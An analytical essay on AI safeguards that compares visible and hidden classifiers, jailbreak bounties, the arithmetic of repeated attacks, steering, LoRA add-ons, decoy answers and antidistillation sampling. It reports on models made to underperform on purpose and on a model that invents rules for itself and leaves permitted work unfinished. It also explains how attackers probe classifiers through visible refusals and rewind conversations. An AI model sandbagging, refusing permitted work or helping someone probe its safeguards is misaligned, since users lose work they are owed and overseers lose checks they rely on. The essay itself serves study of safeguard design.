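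Honest users of AI systems can be in the same position as the deserving applicants. A chemistry teacher who knows that a classifier allows school chemistry but forbids purifying restricted chemicals can word a question to make its purpose clear. Without knowing the rule, the teacher may leave out the detail that would have helped, or give up on a question the system would have answered. Ready, the travel-app developer, had this problem with Anthropic's category of frontier AI development.

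The model fits attackers less well because its loan applicant makes one attempt and will spend only a limited amount on it, while someone who wants help with a weapon may try thousands of times. The result is therefore a good argument for publishing rules that honest people can follow, but not for publishing a list of the classifier's weak points.

To remain useful after publication, a safeguard should probably look for something attackers can't easily change. In their work on review spam, Hardt and colleagues gave the example of a message with a link to malicious software. The spammer can easily reword the message, but removing the link would defeat its purpose. A classifier that checks a chatbot's answer for usable weapons instructions has a similar advantage over one that looks for suspicious words in the question, since an attacker has to get the instructions in some form.

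### Anthropic's published classifiers

Anthropic published a defence of this kind in January 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and their colleagues, describes how they turned written rules into a filter. A language model that lacked the usual refusal training generated questions and answers for each forbidden and permitted category. The team expanded this set by translating and paraphrasing the examples and adding known jailbreak techniques, then trained the classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger, the team could rewrite the rules and generate new examples. This is about as close as a classifier comes to having a replaceable key, though replacing it takes much more work than changing a password.

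Anyone planning to make a chemical weapon could have guessed the rules that Sharma and colleagues published. The rules permitted explanations of school chemistry and household chemicals, and forbade help with acquiring restricted chemicals or scaling up their production. More general rules, such as those in OpenAI's Model Spec, should help an attacker even less. Sharma and colleagues were more careful in describing how they built their system, and stated that they had omitted certain details to keep it secure.

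The team invited 405 people, including experienced testers, to break an early version for rewards of up to $15,000. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The team was looking for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on the vast majority of questions in a field, because someone trying to make a weapon without expertise would need reliable help with many steps. It estimated from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours trying, with a plausible range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400.

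Nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. When the team required about the same detail as that model, the best participant got six. But this early version of the classifiers refused far more than later ones did, which made it easier to defend. The team then built a more practical version that covered chemical weapons. In automated tests with jailbreaks not used in training, the model refused more than 95% of attempts with these classifiers and 14% without them.

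One report at first looked like a complete success. The team found that the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) through after the flag. Sharma and colleagues concluded that developers must test the surrounding software as well as the classifier. The report also shows how outside scrutiny helps defenders, since the safeguard would have let harmful text through even if the published rules and the trained classifier had been perfect.

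The bounty measured how well the classifiers resisted determined people. It was not designed to measure how much publication helps an attacker, which would require giving the design to one group of testers and withholding it from another.

The attacks that later beat these classifiers are at best weak evidence that publication helped attackers. They exploited the split between checking requests and checking answers, which the 2025 paper had disclosed. Sharma and colleagues knew the split could be a weakness, and had trained the request classifier to block attempts to get answers that would be unintelligible on their own. An attacker might have got the idea from the paper, but a skilled one could also have found it by experiment, as Swire's account of repeated attacks would predict.

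Anthropic also published the replacement design. Cunningham and colleagues listed improvements they had yet to make, such as training the main model to resist attempts at disguise and using automated attacks to produce better training data. Other developers can use all of this. Anthropic may have borrowed from other developers too, since the same paper cites OpenAI's published account of a fast first filter that checks whether a conversation is about biology. Anthropic evidently judged that these papers would help defenders more than attackers, and no public evidence so far has proved that judgment wrong.

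### OpenAI's downloadable classifiers

OpenAI went further in late October 2025, when it released the weights of two classifiers, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, for anyone to download (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's new safety tools*). A business writes its own policy in ordinary language, and the classifier reads the policy and applies it to each request or answer. To change a rule, the business edits the policy, whereas an older classifier would have needed new examples and new training.

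Anthropic published an example of its rules but kept its trained classifier private. OpenAI's tool reverses this arrangement, since anyone can inspect the classifier and a business that uses it can keep its policy private. The private policy is a weak key in Kerckhoffs's sense. A key is hard to guess because it is random, but most businesses will forbid much the same things, so their policies are easier to guess.

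David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, told Nolan that the release could help attackers as well as defenders and would make it easier to find ways past these and similar safeguards. With the weights, an attacker can use software to test hundreds of thousands of prompts on his own computer. Nobody can ban his account, and the business he plans to attack can't see his attempts until he uses a prompt that works there. A hidden safeguard, like Swire's hidden camera, can't detect tests run elsewhere. Researchers have also found that attacks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones, so the damage may extend beyond the businesses that install OpenAI's classifiers.

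Defenders can study the weights too, and may find ways to make the classifiers more resistant. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected some short-term problems but thought that sharing defences produces stronger ones in the long run. This is the usual argument for open source, but Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the flaws promptly. Updating a downloadable classifier is also slower than updating a chatbot that one company runs, because every business that has installed the classifier must install the improved version.

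Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thought OpenAI was giving attackers little help because determined ones would succeed anyway. He said his group had come across a method that got past all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time, without looking for one. He thought open classifiers were still useful against less determined people. This is reasonable as long as those people also remain less capable, but a skilled attacker can develop a jailbreak on the downloaded weights and share it with people who couldn't have found it themselves.

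Mavroudis believed OpenAI considered the risk to its own main models low, because it has other safeguards and expert teams that keep testing them. He also thought the free classifiers would appeal to small companies that couldn't train their own. Those companies are less likely to have other safeguards, so they are most at risk if someone works out how to get past the classifiers.

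## What an attacker learns from a visible refusal

Most developers run their classifiers on their own servers, so attackers can't test prompts in private as they could with OpenAI's downloadable classifiers. They have to send each prompt to the developer and see what comes back. If the safeguard is visible, they learn each time whether the classifier flagged the prompt, and after enough tries they will know roughly what it flags.

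Anthropic hid Fable 5's safeguard on AI development, hoping to prevent people from probing it. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a visible downgrade gives everyone an "oracle" they can use to test what sets off the classifier. He quotes a user who claimed that Fable 5 would help with his research if he kept repeating that it was for safety and never used the word "improve". Another had removed every mention of adversaries from a project. Mowshowitz suspected that both were mostly joking or guessing, but any such trick that works for honest users would also work for attackers.

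### How misses and false positives add up

Suppose a classifier misses a forbidden request with probability *p*, and an attacker makes *k* attempts that don't affect one another. The classifier flags any one attempt with probability 1 − *p*, and flags all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one miss is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a safeguard has a miss rate of 10% (a figure chosen only for illustration), an attacker who tries once has a 10% chance of success, and one who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep the chance of any success in 20 attempts to 10%, the developer needs a miss rate of 1 − 0.9^(1/20), or about 0.5%.

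The developer can lower the miss rate by flagging requests with lower scores, but this produces more false positives. How many more depends on how well the classifier separates harmless requests from forbidden ones. Suppose the scores for each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the averages are four standard deviations apart. A developer that accepts a 10% miss rate can set its threshold 2.72 standard deviations above the harmless average, and only 0.3% of harmless requests will be flagged. To get the miss rate down to about 0.5%, it has to lower the threshold to 1.44 standard deviations above that average, which flags 7.5% of harmless requests.

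| Attempts the attacker can make | Miss rate that holds his total chance to 10% | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 38% |

A better classifier would help a lot, but it would take time to build. If its average scores for harmful and harmless requests were six standard deviations apart, the developer could withstand 20 attempts while flagging only 0.03% of harmless requests.

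### When the attacker can check the answer

An attacker who sends 20 requests to a system whose safeguard has a 10% miss rate has an 88% chance of getting at least one full answer, whether the safeguard is announced or hidden. If it is hidden, he will get an average of two full answers and 18 weakened ones, without knowing which are which. Hiding the safeguard helps only as long as he can't tell them apart.

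In much of cybersecurity, an attacker can easily check whether an answer works. If he asked for code that breaks into a program, he can run it on his own copy of the program. In the example, he needs ten attempts on average to get his first full answer, so if each check takes a minute, the hidden safeguard delays him by about ten minutes.

In biology, checking an answer may require laboratory work. If each check takes two weeks and an attacker runs them one at a time, finding the answer that works will take an average of ten checks, or 20 weeks. With a visible safeguard, the attacker could discard the nine flagged attempts immediately and run a single two-week test. Hiding the safeguard therefore helps most where answers are slow and expensive to check.

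Fable 5's hidden safeguard covered AI development, where customers can only partly check the model's help. They can run the training code it gives them, but Anthropic planned to make the help less effective, and less effective code may still run. To detect the safeguard, a customer would have to compare the code with another model's, or with answers to the same question from another account. A travel-app developer is unlikely to do this. A company that trains frontier models compares systems all the time and has the computers to do it, so the customers Anthropic most wanted to hold back were also the best equipped to detect the safeguard. They also knew to look for it, because Anthropic had announced it.

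### What the formula leaves out

Real attempts are not independent. Rewordings of one request resemble each other, so a classifier that flags the first will often flag the next. In the extreme case, where it either flags all 20 or misses all 20, the attacker's chance stays at 10%. But an attacker who studies the notices improves, and his twentieth attempt may be far more likely to succeed than his first. The formula doesn't account for this learning, which is the main benefit he gets from a notice. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported in February 2026 that attackers who see only a deployed model's responses can still defeat its classifiers.

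Many forbidden tasks require several answers from the model. Suppose an attack takes five steps and the classifier has a 10% chance of missing each one. If the attacker has to start over after every flag, only one run in 100,000 will get through. If he can return to the last step that worked and reword the next, he needs about 50 attempts on average. To do that he has to know which step the classifier flagged, so visible refusals are especially useful to an attacker who can rewind the conversation.

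The formula also treats every miss as equally bad. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers have a safety margin like the biology ones, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) it is much larger than for any earlier model. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary therefore usually obtains something harmless, and has to push much further to get the help Anthropic wants to withhold. A miss rate that counts both as failures will make the safeguard look weaker than it is.

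### Limiting attempts instead

A developer could keep its notices but limit how many attempts an attacker gets, by banning accounts or by locking them temporarily after several flags. In the example, cutting an attacker from 20 attempts to five lets the developer reduce false positives from 7.5% to 2.5%.

Bans work badly with strict classifiers. Suppose a developer bans anyone who collects five flags in 100 requests. With a false-positive rate of 7.5%, an honest user who sends 100 harmless requests has about an 88% chance of being banned. With a rate of 0.3%, the chance is well under one in 10,000. The policy is worse than these figures suggest, because they treat false positives as random. In practice, false positives will fall mostly on security engineers, biologists and others whose ordinary work resembles what the classifier is meant to detect.

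An attacker can also get around the limit by opening more accounts, since four accounts with five attempts each restore the original 20. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic was mainly worried about foreign adversaries, and he considers bans on individual accounts almost useless against them. He would still prefer bans, or a list of approved customers, to secretly weakened answers. An approved list would be much harder to get around, but it requires the developer to know who its customers are. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5, the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

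A developer can also answer doubtful requests and monitor them. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic sorts cybersecurity prompts into those it allows, monitors and blocks. If monitored prompts get the model's normal answer, an attacker learns nothing about where the classifier's boundary lies. But the attacker still gets the answer, so monitoring suits requests that look worrying only when someone makes many of them. Fable 5 users also have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, which gives the company time to look for such patterns.

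A limit on attempts doesn't replace a good classifier, but it addresses the underlying problem that attackers can keep trying, and honest users still know what happened to their requests. For cybersecurity, where attackers can check the answers anyway, I think a limit is clearly the better choice.

### What Fable 5's visible safeguards caught

Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned the visible safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Fallbacks occur in fewer than 5% of sessions, but false positives add up for honest users over many sessions, just as misses do for attackers. If every session had a 5% chance of a fallback, someone who opened 20 sessions would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one. The actual rate varies a lot between users and includes requests that the classifiers were right to flag.

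Mowshowitz ran into the safeguards only when he asked Fable 5 about its own system card, and had to use Opus 4.8 for that part of his review. Professional testers had much more trouble. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the fallback rate was 100%, so a score from that test would not have been Fable 5's own. The notices at least let the testers see the problem.

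Anthropic's defence of its broad biology classifier is reasonable. It says that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and that users could meanwhile use Fable 5 for everything else. Anthropic consulted outside experts when it later rewrote the rules.

Complaints that safeguards are too broad are weak evidence that they work, because a classifier can flag many harmless requests and still miss a cleverly worded forbidden one. Anthropic treated such complaints as a sign of quality in its June statement on the suspension of Fable 5, writing that its safeguards were so strong that many users called them overly broad.

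### Attacks on the safeguards

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent comparison. It comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The researchers combined 67 known techniques, such as role-play and encoded text, into 1,500 jailbreaks. They assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. They tried these on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of the five fields.

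The team tested the newest models in July 2026. No universal jailbreak worked on Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but hundreds worked on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 designed by the tester | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $102 to $206, but over $14,200 in biology |
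| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $307 to $581, but over $14,200 in biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in every field |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in every field |

The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound. For a field where FAR.AI's team found no universal jailbreak, the team is 95% confident that an attacker who already has its tools would have to spend at least this much to find one, if one exists.

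Many jailbreaks could exist even though none of the 1,000 randomly drawn combinations of techniques succeeded. If 0.3% of the possible combinations worked, a sample of that size would include at least one about 95% of the time, so the true share is probably lower. But the techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. The automated graders also missed about 24% of the answers that human reviewers counted as successful jailbreaks, so a jailbreak that worked on 80% of requests could have scored around 61% and not been counted as a success.

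The bigger limitation for the argument about probing is that Timm and colleagues left out every attack that adapts to the target's responses. Such attacks cost too much to run on this scale, although the team notes that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The jailbreaks were fixed in advance, so Fable 5's notices couldn't be used to improve them. The result is good evidence that Fable 5 resists people who copy known tricks, but it shows almost nothing about how the model fares against people who learn from each refusal. Despite GPT-5.6 Sol's clean record, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that a universal jailbreak did get help with cyberattacks from that model. Gleave runs FAR.AI and co-authored its leaderboard.

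Anthropic tested Fable 5 against an automated attacker that adapts, built from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals. It gave the attacker a set of short hacking tasks and up to 400 turns, and let it rewind or restart when the safeguards blocked it. Anthropic reports that the attacker got Opus 4.8 to complete 57% of the tasks and Fable 5 to complete 5%. None of FAR.AI's fixed jailbreaks had worked universally on either model, so that test could not distinguish them. Part of the gap exists because Opus 4.8 permits more security work, but the result still suggests that testing without feedback to the attacker can miss large differences.

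Anthropic also ran a public bounty in which people attacked Opus 4.8 behind safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. By 5 June they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated took around 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and only two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task. Both were simpler tasks with legitimate uses. A private competition on Fable 5 itself had produced 2,000 submissions and no successes.

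Participants in both competitions worked under restrictions that real attackers could avoid. They had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks heavily, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. This makes the bounty the closest thing to a test of limiting attackers' attempts, and the results are encouraging. But Anthropic had no comparison group without them, so nobody can tell how much of the success was due to the restrictions.

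Testers with more freedom got further. The UK AI Security Institute combined automated and manual attacks on the final version of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Within a few hours, it had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. About two days later, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a long one. The institute warned against treating these times as a measure of the safeguards' strength, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods. Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting an earlier jailbreak to the launch safeguards on Opus 4.8 and used it to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser.

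Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to update them quickly if someone published a universal jailbreak.

### The June suspension

Three days after the launch, a much smaller bypass led to Fable 5's shutdown. Researchers at Amazon had prompted the model into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June issued an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered people inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to the company's statement, quoted in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026). Since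 Anthropic couldn't tell who was a foreign national, it shut off both models for everyone.

People who defend computer systems were among the customers who lost access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries.

Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor. In its tests, many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On this account, the Amazon researchers got only as far as the safety margin. Anthropic is judging its own product and had every reason to want the model back. Still, it was right to compare the model with weaker ones, because a jailbreak adds little danger if it only produces what an attacker can already get elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have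 no such stake in Fable 5, also call it an "alleged narrow" jailbreak.

Anthropic doesn't explain in its account how the Amazon researchers arrived at their method, so the episode isn't evidence that visible notices helped them. It does show how much a single miss can harm a developer, even when the model's answer is probably harmless. That gives developers a strong incentive to accept more false positives.

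Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and acknowledged that it would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. At a 1% miss rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says, however, that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help with a cyberattack. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

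Anthropic then began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposed to score each jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that needs skilled prompting and many retries would score lower for ease of use. That makes sense for a person typing into a chat window, but an attacker with API access can use a program that detects visible refusals and retries automatically.

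Anthropic also opened a programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, and anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement. The company kept the visible fallback for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. It says in its help pages for the two models that it is still working to reduce false positives.

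## How hidden safeguards change an answer and how they are found out

A hidden safeguard has to produce something that the user will take for the model's ordinary work, whereas a visible one can simply stop the answer. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists the methods that Anthropic named in June for requests about frontier AI development: prompt modification, steering vectors, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT). A developer can also switch models silently, return a decoy, or alter the wording so that the answer makes poor training material for a rival. Outsiders have mostly learned of such measures from developers' documents and mistakes. They can sometimes detect one from the answers alone, but even in the best case this takes hundreds of well-chosen queries.

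### Switching models without notice

The simplest hidden safeguard is a fallback that the user isn't told about. The weaker model receives the conversation so far, and the user gets a complete, fluent answer under the stronger model's name. The developer doesn't need to change either model. OpenAI's rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex worked this way for most users in its first days.

How much the user loses depends on the performance gap between the models, which may be small. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Mythos 5 scored 88%, Anthropic reports 82.7% for Opus 4.8 working alone. Fable 5 passed a fifth of its trials to Opus 4.8. If those trials had been no harder than the rest and the handover had done no damage, Fable 5 should have scored about 86.9%, but it scored 84.3%. The 2.6-point difference may be due to chance or to the flagged tasks being harder, but Opus 4.8 may also do worse when it takes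 over a half-finished task than when it starts from scratch. Without a notice, users won't know to restart the task and will carry on with the second model's work.

### Adding instructions to the prompt

A developer can also change the model's input instead of the model itself. Software adds a few sentences that the user doesn't see, such as an instruction to keep the answer general, and the model responds as if they were part of the request. The developer can write, test and withdraw such an instruction within hours because no model has to be trained.

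Van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI Sandbagging* that instructions can make a model perform worse on selected topics. They prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions that test for dangerous knowledge. The models' scores on those questions fell, while their scores on general questions stayed about the same.

A model interprets an instruction as it does any other text. It may apply the instruction to related subjects it wasn't meant to cover, lose track of it in a long conversation, or mention it in the answer. If the app displays the model's reasoning, the instruction may appear there too, so a developer who wants to keep it secret must also hide or edit the reasoning.

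### Changing the model while it runs

Steering works on the model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. To make a steering vector, a researcher can run the model on two contrasting sets of text, such as expert answers and vague ones, and subtract the average activations for one set from the average for the other. If *h* stands for the activations at some layer and *v* for the vector, the software then replaces

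*h* with *h* + α*v*

each time the model produces a token. The number α sets the strength. Nothing in the prompt changes, so there is no added sentence for the model to repeat.

In May 2024 Anthropic released a harmless public demonstration of feature steering called Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in answers to almost anything because researchers had turned up the internal feature for the bridge. Later that year, Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues at the company tested the technique in *Evaluating Feature Steering*. They found a moderate range in which steering shifted the model's answers without much harm to its general ability. Beyond that range the model got worse at everything, and even within it, steering some features changed answers on seemingly unrelated subjects. Someone using steering as a hidden safeguard would therefore have to find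 a strength that makes the forbidden help less useful but still leaves the answer looking normal.

PEFT changes the model's weights, but only a few of them. In the best-known form, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), the developer keeps a large grid of weights *W* fixed and trains two thin grids, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. A server can keep an add-on this small alongside the main model and apply it only to flagged requests. To weaken the model in one field, the developer would train the add-on on examples of the poorer answers it wants.

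Training on examples gives more control than a single vector. Van der Weij and colleagues also fine-tuned models to conceal particular knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. But the developer only knows how the add-on behaves on requests like those in its tests. Real requests are long and mix different tasks. A programmer might ask for help with a training pipeline and a billing page in the same session.

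Anthropic reports in the model welfare section of the revised card that early prototypes of Fable 5's hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in running copies of Mythos 5. The company compares the behaviour to "answer thrashing", in which a model works out one answer but keeps writing down another. It doesn't say which of the methods was responsible.

The failures appear in the welfare section because the affected copies also showed apparent distress. Anthropic then tracked signs of distress in the text and in the model's internal activity, and found no more in the version it launched than in the unrestricted model. It also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguard and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised objections, and Anthropic says it had resolved the main ones by launch. Mythos 5 later preferred the visible fallback.

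These checks covered distress, and Anthropic gives no matching figure there for how often the launched version still reasoned badly, which a customer would care about more. Weakening help is supposed to make the answer less useful, but a model that loops or contradicts itself can also ruin the harmless parts of a job. The prototypes show that runtime changes to a strong model can do this unintentionally.

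### Decoy answers

A decoy goes further than weakened help because it is written to look like the forbidden material but contains nothing that works. A classifier flags the request, and a model then writes a reply with the expected headings, tone and confidence.

In *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested decoys against automated attackers, which are programs that send a jailbreak, have a second model score the reply, and rewrite the jailbreak until the score is high. A decoy that fools the scoring model makes the program stop early and report a false success. The researchers report that decoys cut attack success rates by up to 92% and, combined with other defences, reduced the success rate of some of the latest attacks to zero.

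The 92% is the best result among several models and attacks, so a developer shouldn't expect it in every case. It also depends on the attacker trusting an automated judge. Someone who asked for an exploit will discover that it is fake when they run it, just as they would discover that an answer had been weakened.

False positives are the stronger reason for caution. If a developer mistakenly flags a chemist's harmless question, a fallback gives the chemist a less expert answer. With a decoy, she gets a false answer designed to be convincing, and she may act on it in a laboratory. The planted bugs that Anthropic's critics feared would have done the same kind of harm.

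### Answers altered to spoil distillation

Distillation is a different problem because each answer may be harmless and even excellent. The developer wants to help the person reading an answer while hindering a company that trains a model on a million such answers.

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to do this in *Antidistillation Sampling*. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and drawing one at random. The researchers change the odds a little, in favour of tokens that would do a student model harm if it trained on them. The next token comes from the distribution

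softmax( log *p*(*x*) / τ + λΔ(*x*) )

where:

- *p*(*x*) is the probability the original model gives to token *x*;
- τ is the temperature, an ordinary setting for how random the choice is;
- Δ(*x*) estimates how much training on *x* would damage a student;
- λ sets how much weight that damage gets.

Softmax turns the scores back into probabilities that add up to 1. With λ at zero, the formula is ordinary sampling.

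The hard part is Δ(*x*), because the developer doesn't know what student the distiller is training. The researchers use a small model of their own as a stand-in. Call its weights θ and its loss on some set of tasks ℓ(θ), where a higher loss means worse performance. One training step on token *x* moves the weights in the direction that makes *x* more likely, which is ∇log *p*(*x*; θ). The loss then changes roughly in proportion to

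Δ(*x*) = ∇ℓ(θ) · ∇log *p*(*x*; θ)

Working this out separately for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. But the same quantity is approximately

[ log *p*(*x*; θ + ε∇ℓ(θ)) − log *p*(*x*; θ) ] / ε

for a small ε. In words, the researchers make a second copy of the stand-in and nudge its weights so that it becomes slightly worse at the tasks. Tokens that the worsened copy likes more than the original get a bonus. The extra cost is two runs of a small model for each token the large one writes.

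Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the temperature is 1, and the bonus λΔ is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The second token's weight rises from 0.4 to 0.4 × e^0.5, or about 0.66, and its probability becomes 52%. Either token may fit the sentence well, so a reader wouldn't notice anything odd about one such choice.

In experiments on school and competition mathematics, students trained on the altered reasoning did much worse than students trained on ordinary samples from a teacher of similar accuracy. The effect held even when the stand-in was a Qwen model and the student was a Llama model, which matters because a developer will rarely guess the right model family. Raising λ makes the student perform worse, but it eventually makes the teacher's own answers worse too. The models tested were small by commercial standards. A distiller who suspects that the reasoning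 has been altered could also have another model rewrite it before training on it. People who read the reasoning to learn from it also get the altered version, unless the developer applies the method only to accounts it suspects.

Anthropic's newer measures seem to aim at collection too. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company says that its techniques in Fable 5.2, the November successor to Fable 5.1, cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. It has also extended to all API accounts a feature called preserved thinking, which prevents distillers from editing Claude's earlier context to draw out its reasoning. A rival that still collected 1% to 10% as much data might train something useful on it if it chose its questions well.

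### Limits built in by training

For AI research, Anthropic has moved away from changing the model when a request arrives. Instead, while training Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it limited gains in some skills that could speed up AI development. Two examples, according to Help Net Security, are optimising accelerator kernels (the low-level programs that do a model's arithmetic on AI chips) and improving language model architectures. Anthropic says the new models roughly match its Opus 5.5 in those areas, and that related abilities, such as carrying out long programming tasks, are unaffected.

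This safeguard is announced but still hidden, because no message appears when a user reaches the limit. June's version used a classifier to assess each request, whereas a limit in the weights applies to everyone, including the vetted customers of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. Users have no classifier to probe, and no harmless request gets weaker help through misclassification.

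Whether a customer can recover the missing skill depends on how Anthropic held it back. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to restore abilities that models had been trained to hide. If Anthropic taught the model to underperform, something similar might work for anyone allowed to fine-tune it. There is less to recover if Anthropic just left out the training that would have produced the skill.

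*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the evaluation organisation METR as saying that the early version it tested "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". METR's findings, including that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, therefore describe a slightly better model than customers can buy. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic may have limited the released model to keep its estimated effect on the company's research below a doubling, a threshold at which Anthropic's safety policy imposes further duties. METR's remark is equally consistent with that suspicion and with Anthropic's stated reason. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic acknowledged the day after the release that it had reached the threshold anyway, on the basis of models still to come.

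A limit set in training can also affect behavior beyond its target. Some of the card's figures, reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), look worrying for this reason. In tests on open-ended research, Mythos 5.2 stopped without running an experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions. In 6% to 13% of medium and hard sessions in repeated coding tests, it left work unfinished that it could have done, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1.

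Anthropic denies that these failures are deliberate. After users accused it of sabotaging their machine-learning projects, Edwin Arbus, who handles its product and community communication, blamed excessive caution. He said Claude sometimes makes rules for itself on long tasks and follows them so strictly that it won't do things it is able and allowed to do. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) adds that the company has seen the problem in its own work and in Opus 5.5, which doesn't have the latest training changes.

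That is decent evidence that early stopping has a cause other than the new limits. The card also reports that different instructions and supporting software can reduce it, which is further evidence because better instructions wouldn't supply a skill the model lacked. Neither point rules out that the limits made an existing fault worse, and the rise from 4% to between 6% and 13% is consistent with that. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without the limits and giving both the same tasks, which only Anthropic can do. The 63% is even harder to interpret without an earlier model's rate on the same research tasks.

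Arbus's suggested remedy gives users a rough check. They can ask Claude to review the rules it has made for itself and drop those it no longer needs. If Claude then finishes the job, it already had the ability to do so.

### Documents and leaks

The easiest and most reliable way to learn of a hidden safeguard is from the developer's own documents, such as the system card that revealed the one in Fable 5, but these documents cover only what the developer chose to include.

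Sometimes an accident reveals a hidden safeguard. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic published the readable source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, through what it called a packaging error. Programmers read it within hours, and one of them, Alex Kim, described in *The Claude Code Source Leak* (2026) a setting that signaled Anthropic's servers to add fake tools to the model's instructions. A tool is an action the model can call on, such as opening a file or searching the web. A rival that trained a model on recorded Claude Code traffic would teach that model to use tools that don't exist.

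This is about the closest thing to a real case of an undisclosed safeguard. Anthropic had said the month before that it was developing ways to make its outputs less useful for distillation, but it hadn't described this one. The leaked code shows that Anthropic built the measure, but not how many sessions it affected or whether it ever spoiled anyone's training data. Claude Code runs on the customer's computer, while the decisive part of the measure runs on Anthropic's, and Kim found that the company could also switch the setting on and off remotely.

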